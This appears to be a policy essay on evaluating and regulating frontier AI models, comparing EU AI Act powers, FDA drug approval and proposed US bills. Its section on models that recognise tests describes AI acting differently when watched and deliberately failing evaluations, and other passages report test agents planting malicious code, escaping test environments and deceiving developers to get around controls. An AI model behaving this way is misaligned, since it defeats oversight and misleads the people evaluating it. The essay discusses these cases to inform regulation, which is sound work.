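The EU addresses some of these gaps by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold. One of several factors in a designation is whether the model has wide reach, which the act presumes if it has 10,000 registered business users. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes that number as a second threshold, but it only creates this presumption. The developer of a model above the compute threshold can also argue that it poses no systemic risk. This arrangement seems the best available, because most companies know in advance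 where they stand and officials can still add an unusually capable small model if they give reasons.

### When the duty begins

Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act applies to the summer's hacks, largely because they happened during testing. Most of the act's duties apply to models that a developer has placed on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

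The Commission has a decent reply, because the act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large training run also counts as a single model, so a version under test may belong to a model already on sale. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on this yet.

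A new statute could avoid the argument by stating what triggers it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that Illinois lists development itself as a trigger, but that the main disclosure duties in American state laws still begin at deployment.

The end of training would be an unclear starting point for these powers, because developers go on training a model long after the main run. Release is easy to identify but comes too late to catch the risks of internal use. Starting at internal use would solve that, but the powers would then cover dozens of experimental versions a year, and fully testing each one would overwhelm any evaluator.

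A workable law might require a developer to send a short notice when a training run crosses the compute threshold. The developer would then have to submit the model for a full test before releasing it or giving it broad permissions inside the company, such as permission to change important code without human approval. The EU already requires such a notice, which a developer must send to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that a model will reach it.

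The law also needs a rule for retesting. The duty should begin again if a change could plausibly add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard. More training, new tools, more time to reason or a looser filter could each do that. The rule should not depend on the developer's version numbers, because a company can call a large change a minor update.

### Copies, tools and records

An evaluator needs at least the launch version of the model, with its safeguards running, and an unrestricted version. Versions saved earlier in training can help evaluators trace when an ability appeared, but a law requiring access to all of them would yield more than anyone could test.

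In the EU, the European Commission decides case by case what access to require, and each decision must specify the components and the deadline. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, a decision can cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the machines that host it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's internal state while the model is running. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have, which is far broader than the API connection that Article 92 mentions first.

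The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum speeds. Without them, a developer could use a slow server to keep evaluators from finishing within a 30-day access period, while never formally refusing access. Suppose a cyber test takes an agent 2,000 steps and the evaluators want 122 runs, as many as AISI did in its tests of Mythos 5. If the runs go one after another, they take about eight and a half days at 3 seconds a step and about 85 days at 30 seconds a step.

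Evaluators also need the software that turns a model into an agent, because a model without good tools can look less capable than it is. And they need the developer's own test results, reports of internal incidents, and the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A statute should name these categories of material and leave the technical list to delegated rules.

### Protecting secrets

Mills reports that developers object to the EU's evaluation rules because of the cost and the risk to their intellectual property. The worry about secrets is reasonable, because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and a government office holding copies from every frontier developer would be an obvious target. But evaluators can work with the weights without taking them away, for example on a secured machine in the developer's data centre. A statute should make that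 the default and require a special reason for removing a copy.

Evaluators need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to pass them. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. But this also removes a record that could help investigators after an accident. When AISI's test agent tried to plant malicious code in an outside project, for example, investigators needed to know exactly what it had done. A better rule would require evaluators to keep a complete log of their own, which investigators could open after an accident.

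Someone also has to decide what counts as a secret, as Anthropic did for METR's November assessment. In EU enforcement proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality. If the Commission disagrees, the company has a week to object before the Commission makes a reasoned decision. But these rules concern documents in a case file and do not oblige the Commission to publish an evaluation.

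### Outside experts and skilled-person reviews

The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It will therefore probably need outside help to run evaluations. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or recruit other experts through an open call.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contract with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out, which matters because few people who know how to test a frontier model have never worked with a company that builds one. METR, which agreed terms with Anthropic several times in autumn 2026, would probably have to explain those terms. The developer may raise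 concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications but has no veto.

British financial regulators have used outside experts in this way for much longer. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a skilled-person review, in which an outside expert reports on a firm at the firm's expense. The regulator sets the scope and approves the expert, and since 2013 it has been able to appoint the expert itself. Companies that work for the firm must help the expert too. The Financial Conduct Authority commissions several dozen reviews in a typical year. A narrow one may cost the firm tens of thousands of pounds, and a very large one many millions.

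An AI version of this power would suit a small public evaluator, which could order a review without employing every specialist needed or paying the bill. It would also give the regulator more control over the evidence, because the regulator would receive the complete report.

The financial version has had two recurring problems. The consultancies that write these reviews often want other work from the firms they review, so payment from those firms can influence them even though the regulator chose them. Reviews can also be far too slow for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority ordered one in 2014 into how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and the reviewers finished in 2016. The authority published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018.

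### What happens when a company refuses

Section 165 of the same British act lets a regulator send an authorised firm a written notice requiring specified information or documents within a reasonable time. The regulator must reasonably need the material for its work but does not have to suspect wrongdoing, so firms treat these notices as a routine part of being regulated. If a firm refuses without a reasonable excuse, a court can deal with it as if it were in contempt, and a magistrate can issue a search warrant.

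A search warrant works for obtaining paper records in London, but it would be much less useful against a developer whose model and engineers are in California.

American drug law handles companies abroad better. Since 2012 it has treated a drug as adulterated if the plant's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. "Adulterated" is the legal category for contaminated and badly made drugs, which nobody may sell across state lines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to prove that anything is wrong with the drug. It cannot force its way into a factory in India or China, but it can have the factory's products stopped at the border.

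Applied to AI, the rule would make it illegal to offer a model if its developer had delayed, denied or limited an evaluation. The words "delays" and "limits" matter because a developer is more likely to supply a slow server or an incomplete copy than to refuse outright. The evaluator would not need to show that the model was dangerous, which it could hardly do without access. The cost of refusing would also grow with the size of the market, whereas a developer can budget for a fixed fine.

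A rule that automatically bans the sale of a model when its developer withholds access needs to allow for honest disputes. A developer might pause access because it had found a security hole in the evaluator's systems, and a ban would punish it for being careful. FDA guidance allows for reasonable explanations when a company delays an inspection, and an AI law could do the same and provide a quick appeal. The rule also would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, since there is no sale to forbid.

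### A 45-day timetable

Suppose a statute allows 45 days from a developer's notice to the evaluator's report. That is the period in a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, which would also create the AI Safety Board that Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes. The evaluators might divide the time like this:

| Days | Work |
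|---|---|
| 0 | Developer files notice, with its own test results |
| 1–5 | Evaluators set up access and check that both copies are complete |
| 6–12 | Standard tests on the unrestricted copy, compared with earlier models |
| 13–28 | Specialists investigate the most worrying results |
| 20–34 | Attacks on the safeguards of the launch version |
| 35–39 | Developer responds and evaluators check disputed findings |
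| 40–45 | Evaluators write and deliver the report |

This timetable is tight but realistic for a well-staffed evaluator that has tested the developer's previous models. It would leave time for mostly independent tests, unlike the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1. It would be too short for a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, since such a trial can take months. It would also be too short to reveal problems that develop slowly as an agent works on one project for weeks. Evaluators would have to study both issues on earlier models or after release.

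As with merger filings, the clock should not start until the notice is complete and the copies work.

Suppose that on day 30 the developer retrains the model to fix a weakness the evaluators found. The evaluators need two days to set up the new version. From day 33 they repeat the seven days of standard tests and the 15 days of attacks on the safeguards at the same time. If the standard results barely change, the specialists' earlier findings probably still hold. The attacks end on day 47, the developer's response takes until day 52, and the report arrives on day 58, 13 days late. If the standard results do change, the specialists also have to repeat their 16 days of work, and the report arrives on day 66.

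With a fixed deadline, the evaluators would have to stop testing on day 34 to leave time for the response and the report. They would have two days to test the version that people will use. A developer could exploit this by saving its biggest changes for the fifth week. But a law that restarted the full 45 days after every change would discourage developers from fixing faults.

The extension should therefore depend on what has changed. A new filter doesn't change the model's underlying abilities, so the evaluators need to repeat only the attacks on the safeguards. If the weights are new, they also need to run the standard tests, and do more specialist work if the results change by more than a margin set in advance. The EU has no fixed timetable of this kind. The Commission sets a deadline for each access decision and can extend it if the developer gives good reasons. This is flexible, but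 companies have little idea how long an evaluation will last.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with full access and enough time, evaluators may get misleading results because a model can detect that it is being tested. Clues can include overly tidy files in a practice network or a request that resembles a published benchmark. In 2026, developers and government testers reported that the reasoning frontier models wrote before acting sometimes said that a task looked like an evaluation. In some tests this happened almost every time.

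Tests of how a model chooses to behave are the most vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested. If a model avoids deceiving people only when it suspects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion. Tests of ability are less vulnerable, since a model that breaks into a network must be able to do so. But a model could fail on purpose, and evaluators may need to train a copy on the task to find out whether it was holding back.

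Bad test results also need careful interpretation, because a model that classifies its situation as simulated may act more recklessly than it would with a real customer.

Evaluators often learn that a model suspects it is being tested because it writes this in its output, but they may not be able to rely on such remarks in future. According to Uuk, the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The European Commission records that the Scientific Panel also discussed the subject at a special meeting on 9 October. If models stop writing such remarks, that will not prove that they no longer suspect a test.

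A statute can give evaluators better ways to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, though it cannot make the test convincing. The EU's power to inspect and modify a model's internal state, for example, would let evaluators repeat Anthropic's experiment and see whether behaviour changes. A law could also require developers to supply realistic material, such as records of actual use with personal details removed, so that evaluators can build less artificial tests. It could forbid developers from training models on the evaluator's tests, and let evaluators keep testing after release through ordinary customer accounts, where a model would have fewer clues that it is being tested.

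The report should state how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. Otherwise, a minister could take "no dangerous behaviour found" as evidence that the model was safe, even if it had detected nearly every test.

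## How medicines regulators decide before a product is sold

Medicines regulators can decide whether a product is sold, whereas an AI evaluator with full access to a model may find a serious fault and still have no say in whether the developer releases it. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it, and many proposals for AI laws borrow from this system. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call this system approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step.

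How strict such a system is depends largely on who has to prove what and what happens if the regulator does nothing. In American drug law, both differ between starting human trials and selling the drug.

### From the first human trial to the decision letter

A company usually tests a new drug on animals first. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The FDA does not usually send a letter of approval, according to *IND Application Process*, a guide from the University of North Carolina.

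The FDA can stop a trial at any time by ordering a "clinical hold", but it must give a reason, such as an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. If the company asks the FDA to lift the hold, the FDA has 30 days to answer in writing.

Letting trials begin unless the regulator objects is tolerable because early trials expose few people. Phase I typically checks for toxicity in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests a larger group of patients for signs that the drug works, and phase III usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company and the FDA can agree in writing on the design of the decisive trials in advance. Once a trial has started, the FDA can depart from that agreement only if the company consents or an essential scientific problem emerges.

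A company now needs explicit approval to sell a drug. Under the original 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. The FDA must refuse a drug if "substantial evidence" of its effectiveness is lacking, according to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion.

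Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies, including clinical trials, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA has traditionally expected at least two such trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes, but the law now lets it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

The company carries the burden of proof. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe," or if there is too little information to tell. Judge Gasch's opinion in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* describes a refusal that the agency issued without a hearing because the company had submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies.

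The FDA's doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the application. They have 180 days by statute, though in practice the agency follows different targets tied to the fees that companies pay. If the agency misses the deadline, the company can ask a court to order a decision, but it cannot sell the drug without approval.

For a difficult application, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The agency chooses the questions, and the committee's vote does not bind it. The FDA then sends a letter that either approves the drug for a stated use or lists the faults the company must fix. A company can appeal a formal refusal in federal court. The judges must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the drug normally stays off the market during the appeal.

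### After the drug goes on sale

The FDA often requires companies to keep studying a drug after it is approved. Of 110 new drugs that the agency approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Companies are slow to finish these studies, perhaps because they are already earning money from the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments after five years.

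To withdraw an approval, the FDA must usually point to new evidence and offer the company a hearing. The evidence is sufficient if it means the drug is no longer shown to be safe, even if it does not prove that the drug is harmful. If the dispute is about whether the drug works, the company must support its request for a hearing with adequate and well-controlled studies, under FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4*. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to public health, but cannot delegate that power to officials.

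| Stage | Who has to show what | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials | Company supplies safety data; FDA needs a reason to object | Trials may begin after 30 days |
| Sale | Company shows that the drug is safe and works | Company cannot sell |
| Studies after sale | Company completes what the FDA required | Drug stays on sale, even if studies are late |
| Withdrawal | FDA points to new evidence; company defends the drug | Drug stays on sale |

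### Routes that require less evidence

American law has several lighter routes for products that don't go through the full process, and each could serve as a pattern for an AI law.

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. For example, it might show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. The surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Neither the law nor the FDA defines that phrase precisely, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, often while selling the drug.

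The inspector general found in 2022 that more than a third of the applications with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their planned completion dates, four of them by more than five years. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and by speeding up the withdrawal of approvals.

AI evaluators already use surrogate measures. A model's score on written virology questions is quick to obtain, but it is only weak evidence of whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory. An AI law could allow provisional release based on the written test and require a laboratory trial afterwards. Experience with drugs suggests that developers should at least have to start the trial before release.

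A company can get clearance for many kinds of medical device by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. This avoids much repeated testing, but small differences can add up as each new device is compared with an earlier one. A hip implant from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, got American clearance this way without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it and a related implant in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one of them.

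The EU's code of practice for AI similarly lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is about as safe as one that has passed. If each new model could be up to 10% riskier than the last and still count as similar, the risk could nearly double after seven models. Comparing every model with the same baseline would prevent this.

Software that changes after clearance needs a different arrangement. Since 2022, US law has let a device company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the effect on patients. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could update its filters or retrain a model within agreed limits if the new version passed the agreed tests.

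Such plans work only if the company can describe its future changes. The FDA doubts that this will always be possible for generative AI. In 2026 it asked the public what should happen if a company cannot fully specify changes in advance, and whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards (DHInsights). Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot that lets companies supply some generative AI devices to patients first and prove their safety later.

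*AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) reports that a British commission has suggested a middle course: provisional licences for new medical AI, named after the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. Manufacturers would have to prove safety in real use before getting full approval, and continuous monitoring would be compulsory. Some people want frontier AI to face the FDA's traditional rules, but medical regulators are loosening such rules for AI.

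### Aducanumab

The approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, shows how a lighter route can go wrong. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) describes two large, nearly identical trials. Biogen stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later it announced that, with more data, one trial had succeeded at the high dose. High-dose patients in that trial declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no benefit. Across both trials, brain scans showed swelling in 35% of high-dose patients, though most of those with swelling had no symptoms.

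In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of an FDA advisory committee voted against aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The FDA still approved the drug the following June through its accelerated route, on the grounds that it removed amyloid plaque from the brain. The agency had never asked the committee whether plaque reduction was an acceptable surrogate for clinical benefit. It gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial.

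Three committee members resigned. European regulators refused to approve the drug that December. Several large American hospital systems declined to offer it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved trials. Biogen's study of the drug in ordinary practice closed with 29 participants. The company withdrew the drug in January 2024 (AJMC (2025)).

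Two committees of the House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating the FDA's approval of Biogen's drug, whose trade name is Aduhelm. According to Heidebrink and Paulson's summary, the committees' staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen, failing to document some of their contacts, and dismissing an unfavourable review by its own statisticians.

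The inspector general then examined 24 accelerated approvals and found similar concerns in three, including aducanumab. Investigators had picked ten of the 24 because of earlier complaints, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often such concerns arise. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed and had not carried out the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

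The FDA had the legal power to refuse aducanumab, but it approved the drug on a different basis after outside experts had assessed the original one. An AI law that allows provisional approval could guard against this by requiring the regulator to name the surrogate measure before testing starts and put it to any expert committee. Hospitals and Medicare provided a further check on the drug because they could refuse to use or pay for it, but frontier AI has no single buyer with that much influence.

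### Evidence on unsafe approvals and on delay

A medicines regulator can approve a drug it should have refused, or refuse or delay one that would have helped patients. Researchers have measured the first error much more often, partly because a patient harmed by a drug is easier to identify than one who died waiting for one.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of them had a new safety problem serious enough for official action over a median of 11.7 years. There were 123 actions: 61 label warnings of the strongest kind, 59 public safety notices and three withdrawals. Problems were more common among drugs that had received accelerated approval and among those approved close to the FDA's deadline. The study was observational,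 so it cannot show that haste caused the problems.

Most of these cases were probably not mistakes. The Hospitalist notes that most of the trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 2,000, there is about a 61% chance that no case will appear in a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 (69%) later had a safety action. That is higher than Downing's 32%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 69% includes milder label warnings. Companies withdrew two of the drugs for safety reasons.

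One bad approval can harm many people. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues compared patients in a Californian health plan who had taken different painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

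*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent estimate of how much life patients lose when approval is delayed. It covers about 179,000 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs under accelerated approval, across 90 uses of the drugs. Based on survival results from the trials, it estimates that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or an average of five months each, compared with what would have happened if the FDA had waited for confirmatory trials.

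But three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received drugs for uses that later lost approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. So early access was very valuable for a few drugs and close to useless for many others, and the FDA could not tell in advance which were which. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* similarly found that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer.

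The older argument about delay concerns drugs that companies never develop. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs after the 1962 law with the number expected from earlier trends, and concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962, and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked.

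For medical AI, the evidence of delay is weaker. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU and only 8% in the United States. It adds that an AI device for detecting skin cancer reached Europe and Australia three years before the FDA authorised it. These figures show that American patients waited longer, but not how many would have benefited from the devices.

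### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

An FDA for AI has had some prominent supporters. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which models would be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". But the order the president signed in June stated that it did not create a licensing regime. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner whose research underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). He argued that drug companies spend around a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) adds that OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model over doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions.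 OpenAI did so voluntarily, and no law would have stopped a competitor from releasing a model with the same test results.

The most basic difficulty in applying drug approval to AI is that the FDA assesses whether a drug is safe and effective for the use on its label, rather than in general. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the labelled use still determines what the company has to test. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent, since the same model may write software, give medical advice and plan a cyber attack. Its benefits and harms may also fall on different people, whereas a drug's main risks and benefits usually fall on the same patient.

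A regulator could avoid some of these problems by testing for specific dangers. It might ask whether a model substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards withstand a fixed number of hours of expert attack. Both questions have measurable answers. But these tests cover only dangers someone has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

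They consider the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and how to estimate its frequency from a large trial. No one has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and experiments to collect it would be too dangerous. An AI regulator would also find it harder to define what it had approved, because customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.

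Withdrawal, the last stage of the drug system, hardly works for open models because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. Both are good reasons to require stronger evidence before an open release than before a hosted one.

AI models can also be dangerous before they are sold. An abandoned drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves can steal an unreleased model and run it. A model can even do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

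Opponents also object to the delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that models often last only 10 to 15 months, and that delaying one could do more harm than delaying a treatment because a single model has so many uses. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use approval to punish companies they disliked. It also objects to the current American system, in which the government can restrict a model without a clear public safety standard.

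### How supporters would adapt the system

Supporters of approval would address risks that arise before release by adding an earlier decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually to get approval before starting. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the licensing of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, and argues that such a regime would be constitutional in the United States. Under its proposal, developers would make the safety case for a model's release before starting development.

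It seems too early to decide on release before training begins, because there is no model to test yet. A developer could only offer predictions from its earlier models, its security arrangements and a plan for testing. A drug company submits roughly the same kinds of information before its first human trial, and the rule for that stage may suit AI better than full approval would. A developer would file its plans, wait 30 days and start training unless the regulator objected. The regulator could still order a hold later if something went wrong. Most training runs would go ahead without an official having to declare them safe.

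The argument about delay depends heavily on how long a review takes. A review of 180 days, the statutory period for drugs, would take up 40% to 60% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months, while a 45-day review would take up 10% to 15%. Developers could also do much of the testing while they finish a model, and an authorised change plan would spare them a full review of every update. But a short review would produce weaker evidence than a drug trial, so the regulator would have to rely more on monitoring after release.

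Requiring approval could also change how developers behave before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because their future profits depend on its approving their new products. AI developers would have the same reason, and they replace their models far more often than drug companies replace their drugs. A regulator that can refuse approval also gets more thorough tests, since a company will usually run whatever tests approval requires.

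Not all supporters want the full system immediately. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a design for approving frontier models, advises governments to seriously pursue a series of preparatory steps before requiring approval for any frontier model.

The history of US drug law supports introducing regulation in stages. The federal law of 1906 let officials act against bad drugs already on sale but did not let them block new ones. Congress required review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved and after scandals had exposed gaps in the existing law. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn in the same way, starting with registration and incident reports. But they acknowledge that the main weakness of this approach is that the first disaster might be hard to recover from.

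## What British and American proposals would make compulsory

Neither Britain nor the United States was close to passing a law requiring frontier AI to be approved the way drugs are in December 2026. Legislators had mostly proposed narrower measures. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In Britain, two parliamentary committees called for new laws that autumn, but the government had not published a bill.

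The proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under an approval regime, a developer cannot release a model until officials approve it, whereas under release by default, it can do so unless someone with the legal power to stop the release acts in time. Most of the American proposals use release by default, including some that their sponsors describe as tough.

### American bills that require testing before release

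The strictest detailed American bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California and New York use. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, supply material such as source code, training data and model weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

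The Energy Department is a plausible choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It already has secure computers and staff with clearance to study weapons of mass destruction, so it could test in secret how much a model helps someone build one.

However, the bill sets no pass mark. A developer must take part in the programme before deploying a model, and the department then gives the developer a report on the model's risks. The bill does not expressly let officials refuse a release because the model did badly. They could probably delay a worrying model by asking for more material, much as the FDA's Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, but a developer that answered every request could eventually release it.

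The main argument for the bill is that Congress would learn from the tests before writing permanent rules. The department would have to send Congress a plan for long-term oversight about a year after the act passed, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The arguments against it are mostly practical: a government store of model weights would attract thieves, and the ban would not cover internal use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Hawley's safety bill or Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

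A bill from Senators Schatz and Warner, both Democrats, would create an AI Safety Board and give it 45 days to examine a model before release. The fixed period would give developers more certainty than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which lets officials keep asking for material. A dedicated board also would not be part of a department that has to attend to nuclear weapons. But it would have to recruit all its evaluators, and 45 days is a long wait for a developer whose competitor has just launched a model. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the Schatz-Warner bill in September 2026.

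### Audits, incident reports and shutdown orders

Several House proposals would leave the decision to launch with the developer and regulate other parts of its work.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would require regular audits and override state AI laws for three years. Audits do not delay launches, which makes them easier for companies to accept, and auditors can examine how a company uses models internally. But auditors usually compare a company's conduct with a standard, so the result depends on who wrote the standard. Regular peer reviews, for instance, did little to expose bad auditing at America's largest accounting firms.

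The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require developers to report safety incidents to the federal government within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, lists some of the events that count: unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. Unlike California's SB 53, the federal bill would count a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. According to the essay, the bill also requires no minimum damage and no evidence of catastrophic risk.

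The essay, written by a non-lawyer, reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. If that is right, OpenAI would have had to report most or all of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Opponents could fairly object that officials would receive too many minor reports to handle. The essay sees an advantage in such a broad duty, because test environments connected to a network always leak eventually, so a company that wanted to stop filing reports might have to build models that do not try to escape. But a company could also reduce its reports by looking less carefully for escapes, so the duty would work better if someone outside the company could inspect its logs.

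The July attack on Hugging Face led to the "kill switch" bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced that month. It would generally apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, these companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down completely.

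The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to use the switch, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to slow a model down instead of shutting it off. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, the smallest company the bill covers would owe a year's revenue from its AI systems after 25 days.

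Lieu argued that "we are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". Moran said AI should keep advancing and people should remain able to control it. Two groups that favour safety rules, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill. Senator John Kennedy planned a kill switch bill of his own for September.

The requirement to build a working shutdown system is probably the most useful part, because a company can't improvise one during an emergency. The power to order its use is more troubling, because a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss could turn off a product that hospitals and businesses rely on. The system also would not work on downloaded copies of open models.

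### The Senate talks

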